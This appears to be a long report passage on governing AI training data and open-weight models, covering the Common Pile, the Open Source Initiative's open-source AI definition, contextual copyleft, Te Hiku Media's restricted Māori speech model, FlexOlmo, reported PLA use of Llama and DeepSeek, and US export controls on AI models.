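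Huang and Siddarth doubted that copyright or individual ownership would help much. Stricter copyright could strengthen companies that already hold large collections, and publishers might simply add training rights to their standard contracts. It is often impossible to tell who owns a piece of web text, and payment by quantity would reward people for being "more online". Neither approach deals with the quality of the web as a whole. They proposed three remedies instead:

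- A consortium of AI companies, researchers and others would monitor the effects of AI on public information, audit models, set standards and build shared tools for detecting AI-written text. Members or taxpayers would fund it.
- AI companies would contribute high-quality datasets, including data about how people use their models, to a repository that outsiders could study.
- People who supply specialised data or feedback would receive a share in the resulting model or a say in how it is run. A group of artists, for example, could train an image model together and decide who may use it.

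The first two would return something to the commons without calculating what each contributor is owed, but voluntary funding is open to the free-riding that Olson described. The third gives contributors the most power but, like a data trust, works best for specialised data that is hard to replace. It therefore offers little to the millions of people who have each written a few forum posts.

### Pools of open text

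Other researchers avoided negotiation by collecting text that anyone may use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains about 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government records, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of over a million videos.

The team accepted a text only if it was in the public domain or carried a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which excluded licences that forbid commercial use. People often repost copyrighted work under a false licence, so the team left out sources where it could not be confident that the owner had chosen the licence. For ordinary web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may apply only to a single picture. It also excluded text written by AI models trained on unlicensed material.

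The collection is less varied than its total size suggests, because computer code makes up about 63 percent of the raw data and patents another 13 percent. News takes up less than half a gigabyte. After removing duplicates and poor material, the team had 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. It trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, and repeated the better sources to get enough text. The table shows average scores on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

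| Model | Tokens used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, shorter training | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 (7 billion weights) | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma, longer training | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion weights) | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

Open text was therefore good enough to train a model that matched 2023 models of the same size. Comma was much better than Llama 1 at coding but clearly worse at some tests of everyday common sense, probably because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, was far ahead of both. Its developers had advantages besides more text, but matching its 36 trillion training tokens with the Common Pile would mean repeating the whole filtered collection nearly 80 times.

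In a smaller experiment, Kandpal and colleagues compared the quality of several datasets by training identical models on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8 across the tests, against 37.6 for the best of the earlier openly licensed collections and 43.7 for FineWeb, which is unlicensed web text. Unlicensed text therefore kept an advantage even at equal quantity, although the Common Pile model did as well or slightly better on the tests of academic knowledge.

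Libraries hold another large supply of text. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released *Institutional Books 1.0*, the text of 983,004 volumes that Google had scanned at Harvard, about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. They included only books that a shared library database lists as public domain. About 60 percent of the full scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so the books are useful for history, literature and long passages of prose but contain nothing about recent events. Some of the language is racist or otherwise offensive.

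The Common Pile is open to everyone, including companies that build closed models. But Harvard's team initially required users to accept a non-commercial licence and leave their contact details, because it wanted to develop rules with the people who used the books. These terms gave the library some of the control that Ostrom's communities had, but kept out commercial developers.

Pooling has given small developers more usable data than licensing or the proposed trust, and it lets them publish the data along with the model, whereas hosts removed the Pile, an earlier dataset, after copyright complaints. Pooling has not brought contributors money or votes. Most of the writers in Harvard's collection are dead, and many people who chose an open licence did so before anyone trained chatbots. Kandpal and colleagues accept that an open licence does not show that the copyright owner had AI in mind.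 Many of the licences require credit, which developers can easily give in a list of sources, but researchers still have no reliable way to trace a model's answer to the people whose writing shaped it.

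## Whether open weights require shared data, 2022 to 2026

Comma's developers could publish its training data because they used only text that anyone may copy. Most developers of open-weight models release the weights but not the training data. Since 2022, people have argued over whether such a model counts as open and whether people whose work was used to train a model have any claim on it.

### Four combinations

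Developers decide separately whether to release a model's training data and its weights. OpenAI keeps both private for GPT-5. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 without the training data, and most leading Chinese models follow the same pattern. According to *Apertus* (2025), open-weight developers often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

Apertus, a Swiss model, was trained only on openly available sources, in 1,811 languages. Its developers applied opt-outs retroactively, so if a site owner had blocked AI crawlers, they also dropped older copies of the site's pages. OLMo, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, likewise comes with its training data.

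Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, restricts access to both its data and its model weights. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 volunteers and used the recordings to train software that transcribes Māori. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and lets outsiders use them only on terms meant to benefit Māori people.

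| Combination | Who can inspect it? | Who can rebuild it? | Who can alter it? | Who can veto it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data, closed weights (GPT-5) | OpenAI and anyone it admits | OpenAI | OpenAI; customers only as far as its services allow | OpenAI, at any time |
| Private data, open weights (DeepSeek-R1) | Anyone, for the weights; DeepSeek, for the data | DeepSeek; others can only approximate it | Anyone with enough computing power | DeepSeek before release; nobody afterwards |
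| Shared data, open weights (OLMo, Apertus) | Anyone | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power | The developer before release; nobody afterwards |
| Community-governed data, restricted model (Te Hiku Media) | Te Hiku and people it approves | Te Hiku and people it approves | Te Hiku and people it approves | Te Hiku, as guardian for the community |

The arrangement that gives contributors the strongest continuing say gives outsiders little access. The data behind OLMo and Apertus is mostly open access, not a commons in Ostrom's sense. Site owners could keep their pages out of Apertus's training data, but they had no vote on the model's release.

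### The definition of open source AI

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. That definition requires developers to publish the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A computer translates this text into object code, which machines can run but people can hardly read. In October 2024, after a two-year process, the Initiative published version 1.0 of a definition of open-source AI. Because nobody writes an AI model line by line, the Initiative had to decide what corresponds to source code.

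The definition keeps the four freedoms of open-source software: to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To qualify, a developer has to provide three things:

- the weights, on terms that preserve those freedoms;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

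The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes.

| Class of data | Example | What the developer owes the public |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Books in the public domain | The data itself |
| Public | Web pages that people may read but not republish | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | A newspaper archive sold under licence | Full details of where to get it, even if it costs money |
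| Unshareable | Patient records | A detailed description |

These answers include the duty to share open data, but the definition itself requires only a list of public data and where to find it. Under either version, the hospital group could keep its patients' notes private and still publish an open source model. It would have to describe the notes well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set, and the base model it started from would also have to qualify as open source.

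Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. OLMo, Google's T5 and EleutherAI's Pythia passed. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence.

Many critics wanted the data itself. The French consultancy inno3 compares weights to object code, with the data and training scripts as the source. On this view, publishing only the weights is like publishing a program that people can run but not properly understand. The data is also the best evidence in an audit. An auditor who has only a description of the data, such as "40 million news articles", can't check whether a particular article was included or whether someone had planted false ones.

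Critics on the Initiative's forum proposed compromises. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* would have required public data but not openly licensed data. It noted that Amazon's cloud service already hosts Common Crawl for free, so size and legal risk had not prevented publication. *Welcome diverse approaches to training data* would have let developers use proprietary data if they gave people the right and the means to modify the system to use only open data. A critic quoted in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* objected to the "obtainable" and "unshareable" classes of data. The objection to obtainable data has force, since a list of suppliers is of little use to a university if their archives cost $50 million.

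The Open Source Initiative replied that laws that permit training on data often forbid republishing it. Patients may agree to let researchers train a model on their records without agreeing to let strangers read them. The Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) added that copyright differs between countries and that every large dataset contains some copyrighted work by accident. If developers had to share all their data, one who discovered a copyrighted novel in the dataset would have to stop calling the model open source. The Initiative thought that this requirement would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

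EU copyright law has an exception for scientific research, separate from its opt-out system for text mining. According to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), research institutions training models routinely move away from the research exception. A publicly funded consortium that wants to publish a model for everyone to use may therefore have less text to work with than the law allows researchers.

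The Initiative also denied that data is the source code of a model, because developers usually modify a model by fine-tuning its weights. This is a good argument when developers want to add abilities, since the hospital group needed no pretraining data to teach its base model about diagnosis. But if the group found that the base model had learned a dangerous error from one medical website, it would need the original data, or a close substitute, to train a version without that site. The definition therefore protects the freedom to modify a model better than the freedom to study it.

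Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) supported the definition mainly because it made clear what does not count as open source, but called its approach to data contentious. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that Stefano Maffulli, then director of the Open Source Initiative, described version 1.0 as a starting point.

### Openwashing and the proposal for a data commons

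"Openwashing" means claiming the benefits of openness while keeping important parts of a system closed. Garrido-Merchán draws on a critique by Widder and colleagues, who argued that publishing weights does not by itself reduce the concentration of power. A company can publish a model and still keep the data and chips needed to make another.

The "open source" label has legal value because the European Union's AI Act includes exemptions for open source AI. A company that gets the label without disclosing its data may avoid duties its competitors must meet. Licence terms also matter. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that the Llama 3.1 licence limits very large platforms, as Llama 2's did, and also sets conditions on marketing and naming.

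The charge is fair when a developer calls such a model "open source", but much weaker when the developer calls it "open-weight" and states what is missing. DeepSeek-R1 is useful to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines, even though the hospital can't see the training data. The Initiative insists that its standard is pass or fail, which makes sense for a legal exemption, but a hospital choosing a model needs to know which parts it will get.

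In January 2025 the Initiative and the think tank Open Future published *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a proposal for the data that the definition had not required developers to release. Tarkowski wrote it after a workshop in Paris with people from Common Crawl, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and other organisations. It recommends moving from open data to a data commons, which would include restricted data under trusts, cooperatives and similar bodies. The proposal would also give a role to archivists, the communities that the data describes, and others whom AI developers had largely ignored.

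The proposal covers how to prepare data, express owners' preferences, appoint stewards, limit environmental damage, compensate contributors and change public policy. It makes the definition's compromise easier to defend, because approved researchers might still be able to use data that nobody can publish. For example, the hospital group could let an independent auditor search its notes in a secure room. But such access would require institutions that mostly do not exist yet, and the definition does not require developers to join one.

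### Should models built from shared work be shared?

Some supporters of a data commons appeal to reciprocity, arguing that a developer who trains a model on shared work owes the public that model. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, say that generative AI has broken the web's old exchange of content for visitors and acknowledgement. Publishing the weights would give something back to everyone whose pages the developer had copied, without the need to calculate each page's value.

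But developers could fulfil a duty to give something back without publishing weights. They could offer contributors money, credit, better hosting for Wikipedia or a vote on how a model is used. Many authors, including many whose work is in the Common Pile, have already given permission without asking for anything of the kind.

A more practical objection is that whoever has the most computing power benefits most from a release. Suppose 10,000 programmers answer questions on a forum, and a developer trains a model on their answers and publishes the weights. A cloud company with plenty of chips sells access to a million customers, makes $10 million a year in profit at $10 per customer, and owes the programmers nothing. The programmers can download the model too, but so can everyone else, and the largest version won't run on their laptops.

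Garrido-Merchán calls this free-riding, because the companies best able to exploit a shared resource may contribute least to its upkeep. But the example overstates the companies' advantage. If 20 cloud companies offered the same model, competition would push down the price and much of the $10 million would go to customers. The programmers could also study the model and keep using it after its developer lost interest, neither of which they could do if the weights stayed closed.

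In *A data pathway to building public AI*, Tarkowski of Open Future proposes that the developers of public, open source models be the main users of shared datasets. Otherwise, Tarkowski argues, the data mostly helps large companies that already have the means to use it, or its stewards have to restrict access so tightly that the public gains little. Tarkowski wants Europe to build a leading open source model that others could adapt, with public computing power available on conditions that serve public goals.

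This is a better argument for release than reciprocity alone because it also addresses who can afford to use the data. It applies best to general models built from the public writing of millions of people, who could hardly negotiate individually, and less well to a small community that can decide for itself. A debt to contributors also cannot justify exposing other people to a dangerous model. If a model trained on Wikipedia could help someone make a pathogen, the people at risk would include many who had never edited an article.

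### Contextual copyleft

Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License allow anyone to change a program, but require those who distribute the changed version to publish its source code on the same terms. In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) proposed extending this requirement from code to the models trained on it. They published the final version in a law journal in 2026.

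If a programmer published code under the new licence and a company trained a coding model on it, the licence would treat the model as a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an older one. The company would then have to make information about the model's design and training data freely available and extend copyleft terms to the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this would give programmers more control, encourage open models and make openwashing harder.

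Whether the licence would bind anyone depends on several unsettled questions.

A licence can impose conditions only on a developer who would otherwise infringe copyright. If training counts as fair use, an American company can ignore the licence. Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* reports that the researchers consider their scheme feasible only if training on open-source software is not fair use. In the European Union, a programmer who had not opted out of text mining would have a similar problem.

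When inno3 examined the question, no court had decided whether a model trained on copyleft material is a derivative work of that material. Courts in London and Munich, in cases about Stable Diffusion and song lyrics respectively, disagreed on the closely related question of whether weights can contain copies. A programmer has a stronger case that a model is a derivative work if it reproduces their program word for word than if it has only learned how loops work.

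Ordinary copyleft applies when someone distributes a modified program, but a company that keeps its weights on its own servers distributes nothing. To cover such a company, the new licence would have to take effect during training, where the fair use defence is most likely to defeat it.

Programmers may struggle to prove that a model was trained on their code, because companies with closed data don't say whose code they used. *Share Alike and ML*, a study from the University of Amsterdam, lists tracing the use of a work among the main obstacles to share-alike licences, along with the status of derivatives and the exceptions in copyright law. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* adds that individual creators would need considerable resources to enforce their terms. A licence may also come from someone who doesn't own the copyright, and *Talkin' 'Bout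 AI Generation* (2023) points out that anyone who relies on such a licence still infringes the real owner's copyright.

Even a licence that courts upheld might have little effect. If 5 percent of public code carried it, a developer could leave that code out and train on the rest. The hospital group might do the same, to avoid any risk of having to disclose its patients' notes because of a few thousand lines of code. The licence would have more effect if most large projects adopted it together.

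Nobody had issued a final licence text by June 2026, according to DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues also acknowledged that open models are easier to misuse than closed ones, and considered regulation necessary alongside the licence. Copyleft for ordinary software rarely raised this problem. A duty to publish is harder to justify when the published material could help an attacker, and the people the attacker might harm would have no say in a programmer's choice of licence.

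### Communities that keep their models restricted

Copyleft rests on the assumption that contributors want wide release, but many Indigenous communities have had bad experiences with openness because researchers published information about them without asking or sharing the benefits. In 2019 an international group concerned with Indigenous data drew up the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They supplement the earlier FAIR principles for making research data useful to others, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under CARE, the people described by a dataset should also have authority over how others use it.

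A dataset of Māori speech could fully meet the FAIR principles and still violate CARE. Te Hiku is cautious because schools once punished Māori children for speaking their language, and many families lost it. Volunteers made the recordings to revive the language, and Te Hiku does not want outside companies to turn them into products and sell those back to the volunteers. If Te Hiku published the weights of its speech model, any company could build such a product without the recordings.

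The Initiative's definition allows developers to withhold data, partly to protect Indigenous knowledge, but requires them to let anyone use the finished model for any purpose. Te Hiku could therefore keep its recordings private and still qualify, but it would not qualify if it reserved the model for uses that benefit Māori people.

Restriction also has disadvantages for the community. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known licences for sharing creative work, wrote in March 2026 that communities face a "false choice" between exploitation and exclusion. Companies may exploit data that communities open, but other people's models may represent communities badly if they close their data. Closing one dataset also does not stop others from training models on a language. OpenAI included Māori in Whisper, a speech model published in 2022 and trained on recordings from the internet.

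CARE does not settle who speaks for a community. Some Māori speakers might want the recordings used as widely as possible so that every phone could understand their children, while others might object to any commercial use. Te Hiku's authority rests on local trust, which a body representing "all Wikipedia readers" or "everyone who has posted online" probably could not earn.

### Contributing without handing over the data

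FlexOlmo, a model design from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, offers data owners something between publishing and refusing. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, divided a language model into parts called experts, each trained on one owner's data. The process has five steps:

1. The developer trains a general model on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
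2. Each owner adds an expert and trains it on its own machines. The public parts stay frozen, so that experts which have never met will still work together.
3. The owner sends back the expert's weights and a short numerical description of its subject, but not the data.
4. The developer combines the experts with a router, which chooses the most suitable ones for each token.
5. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that expert and its entry in the router. Nobody has to retrain the rest.

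Shi and colleagues tested a version with a public expert and experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The table gives average scores on 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| Best earlier way of merging separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on pooled data, same amount of computation | 46.3 |
| One model trained on all the pooled data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

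Keeping the data separate scored 3.7 points lower than pooling all of it and using twice as much computation. A larger version with seven added experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing its news expert made it worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

Shi and colleagues ran these tests with imaginary owners and used public datasets in place of private ones, so the results do not show how real hospitals or newspapers would cooperate. Each owner also needs chips and engineers. Training the public model took 512 advanced chips for three days, and each owner then trained on a twentieth as many tokens. That suggests a few thousand chip-hours per owner, or perhaps $10,000 at rental prices of a few dollars an hour, which a hospital group could afford but most novelists could not.

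Some data can still leak through the weights. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave FlexOlmo the opening of each one and let it try ten times to continue the text. It closely reproduced 0.7 percent of the documents, compared with 1.6 percent for a model trained only on the mathematics data and 0.1 percent for a model not trained on that data. At 0.7 percent, a million patient notes would yield 7,000 near-copies, although the rate for notes may differ. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

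Withdrawal has two limits. An owner can remove a whole expert, but if one patient withdraws consent, the hospital has to retrain its expert without that patient's record. The more important limit is that the Allen Institute published FlexOlmo's weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep an expert after its owner withdraws it. The hospital group would keep its veto if the combined model ran on a server that the participating hospitals governed together. If they published the weights, they would lose control of what the model had learned from their records, though they would still control the records themselves.

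### Whether open weights make a commons

Garrido-Merchán's 2026 taxonomy is meant to classify all these arrangements. It divides the resources behind AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests and shared software) and energy. It then uses a grid of 40 cells to show which of Ostrom's eight design principles each institution applies to each layer. A data cooperative, for example, lets its members make the rules for data but usually has no computing power. A public supercomputer has computing power, but officials decide who may use it.

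Garrido-Merchán concludes from this that open weights are only "the entry condition" for a commons. A model becomes a commons when a community also governs the data, computing power and documentation behind it. Otherwise, whoever controls a part that is not shared can restrict access again. Llama's users, for instance, depend on Meta for any later version.

Garrido-Merchán also claims that institutions last longer when they cover several layers, but the evidence is thin. The grid's ratings are the author's own judgements, which the article describes as a map and not a measurement, and its broadest institutions are recent or only partly built. Some of the oldest digital commons are open-source software projects, which the taxonomy places in the knowledge layer alone. Published weights are also hard to close off, so the danger of closure applies mainly to future versions and to the chips needed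 to run them.

Garrido-Merchán defines a commons as a resource to which a defined community controls access under its own rules, and accepts that Indigenous communities may restrict what others do with their data. Te Hiku's recordings fit that definition. If the same community governs the model it trained on them, the model should fit too, even though outsiders can't download the weights. Garrido-Merchán is right that open weights are not enough to make a commons, but by this definition they are not a necessary "entry condition" either.

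## Military use of open models, 2024 to 2026

Meta cannot control how people use the copies of Llama they have downloaded, whereas Te Hiku Media can turn away anyone who wants to use its speech model in a way it dislikes. Llama's licence prohibited military use, but on 1 November 2024 Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted the model.

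### What the Chinese researchers built

The best-known example was ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that its six developers came from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The developers fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue to help gather intelligence and answer questions.

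According to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, a civilian chatbot that other researchers had made from the same Llama model. The scores came from BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference text. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. (The Reuters story says that ChatBIT beat models about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. That figure was an estimate of Vicuna's ability, not ChatBIT's.)

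Training on military text made ChatBIT better at answering military questions than a closely related model without that training. This doesn't show that ChatBIT could help a commander, and a search engine could also have described the laboratory.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that developers normally use. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are for pretraining, which Meta had already done, and fine-tuning needs far less text.

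Both reports call the base model Llama 2, but they date its release to early 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Cheung also mentions one trillion tokens of training text, which is the figure for the original LLaMA. Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers before it leaked. ChatBIT may therefore have started from leaked weights, although anyone could download Llama 2 by the time the ChatBIT paper appeared.

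Other Chinese researchers did use Llama 2. A team at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, had it choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second AI system made quick adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at an institute of the arms manufacturer Norinco studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

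None of these papers shows that the PLA used Llama in service. ChatBIT's developers did not say whether anyone had deployed it, and they described strategic planning and command as future uses. Cheung called Meta's licence terms "paper tigers", which seems right. Meta told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the rule.

### Meta's offer to the US military

Three days after the reports, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. According to *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Oracle was already using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence still prohibited military applications.

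Meta's ban on military use had probably restrained American contractors more than the PLA. Lockheed Martin had reason to comply because it has lawyers and signs contracts with Meta's partners, but Meta had little chance of enforcing the ban against the PLA in court.

The US military could also get capable models without downloading weights. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Anthropic was offering its closed Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir. With open weights, these agencies could also run and alter a model inside their own data centres.

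### From Llama to DeepSeek

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says many Chinese laboratories built on the American model Llama and its architecture until DeepSeek released R1, a little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the public evidence on military use of open weights now comes from the PLA's requests for Chinese models.

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents that the PLA published over three years. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint investigation that cited further notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes some of them. The Jerusalem Post carried an October 2025 Reuters review of research papers, patents and tenders.

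| Date | Use | Evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network | Procurement notice | IANS |
| February 2025 | Norinco's P60, a self-driving combat-support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek | Public unveiling | The Jerusalem Post |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek in a cyber training range, for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | Procurement notice | McFaul and Bresnick |
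| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | Request for 16 Nvidia chips | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images | Procurement notice | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | Procurement notice | IANS |

Another request called for DeepSeek in systems for propaganda and "psychological attack". *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns (2026)* mentions less aggressive uses in medical records, clinical decisions and software development. The software development uses Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks. A military that keeps its network cut off from the internet can't use a model that runs on someone else's servers.

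A procurement notice shows what a unit wanted to buy. It is weaker evidence than a delivered system and much weaker than a system that worked in combat. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not support comprehensive claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement notices for tools based on DeepSeek over six months. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 50, that is one notice in 90,000. However, most of the other notices have nothing to do with AI, and the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects.

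Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, which covers the speed of the assessments but not their quality. The Jamestown Foundation found that experts at a PLA artillery academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles and warned that another DeepSeek model, V3, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

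### When a release strengthens an army

Releasing a model's weights adds to an army's power only if the model is better than anything the army could otherwise build, buy or steal, including open models already published. The army must also have the chips, data and skilled people to use it, since a better model is of little use to a unit that can't run it or connect it to its radar.

A crude way to combine these conditions is to assume that an army's usable capability equals its lowest score on any of them. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three imaginary actors.

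| | State with leading laboratories | Middle power | Armed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model without the release | 85 | 40 | 20 |
| Released model | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Chips | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Data, staff and integration | 70 | 65 | 25 |
| Usable capability before | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Usable capability after | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Gain | 0 | 20 | 5 |

States with their own AI laboratories gain nothing from openly released weights, because they already have weights and lack chips. Middle powers gain the most, since they can afford data centres and engineers but can't afford to train a leading model. Armed groups can get the same weights but can do little with them.

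PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with letting them run advanced reasoning on less advanced Chinese chips, so an efficient model can partly make up for weaker hardware. Military power is also relative, so two rivals that download the same model and benefit equally gain no advantage over each other.

China now has leading AI laboratories, though this was less true in 2023. Llama probably gave the PLA little direct military benefit, but it gave Chinese laboratories a useful start, and the PLA now buys tools based on their models. The test can miss slow effects like this if it covers only what an army does with a model in the model's first year.

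DeepSeek's own releases may not add much to the PLA's access, because the Chinese government has other ways to obtain a Chinese company's model. The House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. From this the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel to each other, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. Open weights do help contractors, who can start work without negotiating access to the model. Private firms won most of the PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools that the Jamestown Foundation found.

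Closed American models have helped the PLA as well. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers trained military systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. This technique, called distillation, produces small, specialised models that can run locally, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). Withholding weights still makes the work harder, because the developer of a closed model can look for suspicious accounts and ban them, but it blocks only one of several routes.

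Sources disagree about whether the PLA lacks chips. A senior colonel at its National University of Defense Technology told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, says China has more than enough of its own for military purposes. Reuters found that 35 patent applications from that university and a group of other defence-linked universities mentioned Nvidia's A100, a restricted chip, while 15 mentioned Huawei's equivalent. This shows a preference for Nvidia, but the researchers may have bought the chips before the ban.

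Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that most governments will build on open models, because they will never be able to train a leading model and not all of them can afford expensive closed services. A closed service also leaves a defence ministry dependent on a foreign supplier, which may withdraw it in a crisis. Open weights avoid this dependence. Whether that is welcome depends on the country, but a developer that publishes weights for an ally also makes them available to governments under sanctions.

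An armed group without a data centre can run a small model on a laptop. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, argues that cheap, open, dual-use AI makes weapons based on it more accessible to non-state actors. The small gain in the table may understate the danger, because attacking a crowd takes far less capability than defeating an army.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied this problem since 2025. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) outlined two phases of work: mapping how malicious actors could get access to AI capabilities, and then assessing whether existing arms control and non-proliferation agreements could help. UNIDIR's November 2026 study, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state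 actors and why policy has not kept up with the technology.

Older arms control agreements are hard to apply to model weights because nobody can count the copies of a published model. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can count fuel rods, and a bomb requires material that is hard to make and hide. Governments can still restrict other things armed groups need, such as explosives, drone parts and money, which are probably better targets for controls on those groups.

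### Export controls and published weights

Export controls are rules on what may cross a border. Cremean (2026) notes that American controls cover services, technology and information as well as goods. They can also apply inside the United States when a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national there.

Export controls generally do not cover technology that its owner has already published, meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. This exemption lets scientists publish research without a licence. It has exceptions, such as certain computer files for making guns, so the government could in principle add one for model weights.

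In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some closed weights under export control for the first time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exclusion for published weights. A company that kept its weights private might have needed a licence to send them to a foreign branch, while a company that posted similar weights for anyone to download would not have needed one.

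There were reasons for this, although it looks absurd. A licence requirement cannot bring back weights that people already have. A developer who publishes weights also cannot check the nationality of everyone who might receive a copy, so requiring a licence for publication would come close to a ban. Just Security similarly argued that export controls on open models would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home.

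The rule never took effect in practice. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in November 2026.

The US government first tried to control particular models in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to either of two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers. The order treated use of a hosted model as an export even though the weights stayed on the company's servers.

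The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. This is the marginal-risk argument, which supporters of open weights also use. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

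The order shows that controls on closed models are powerful, because Anthropic could cut off every user at once. No developer could have done that with published weights. But a foreign government that saw this happen has a stronger reason to choose a model it can download, possibly a Chinese one.

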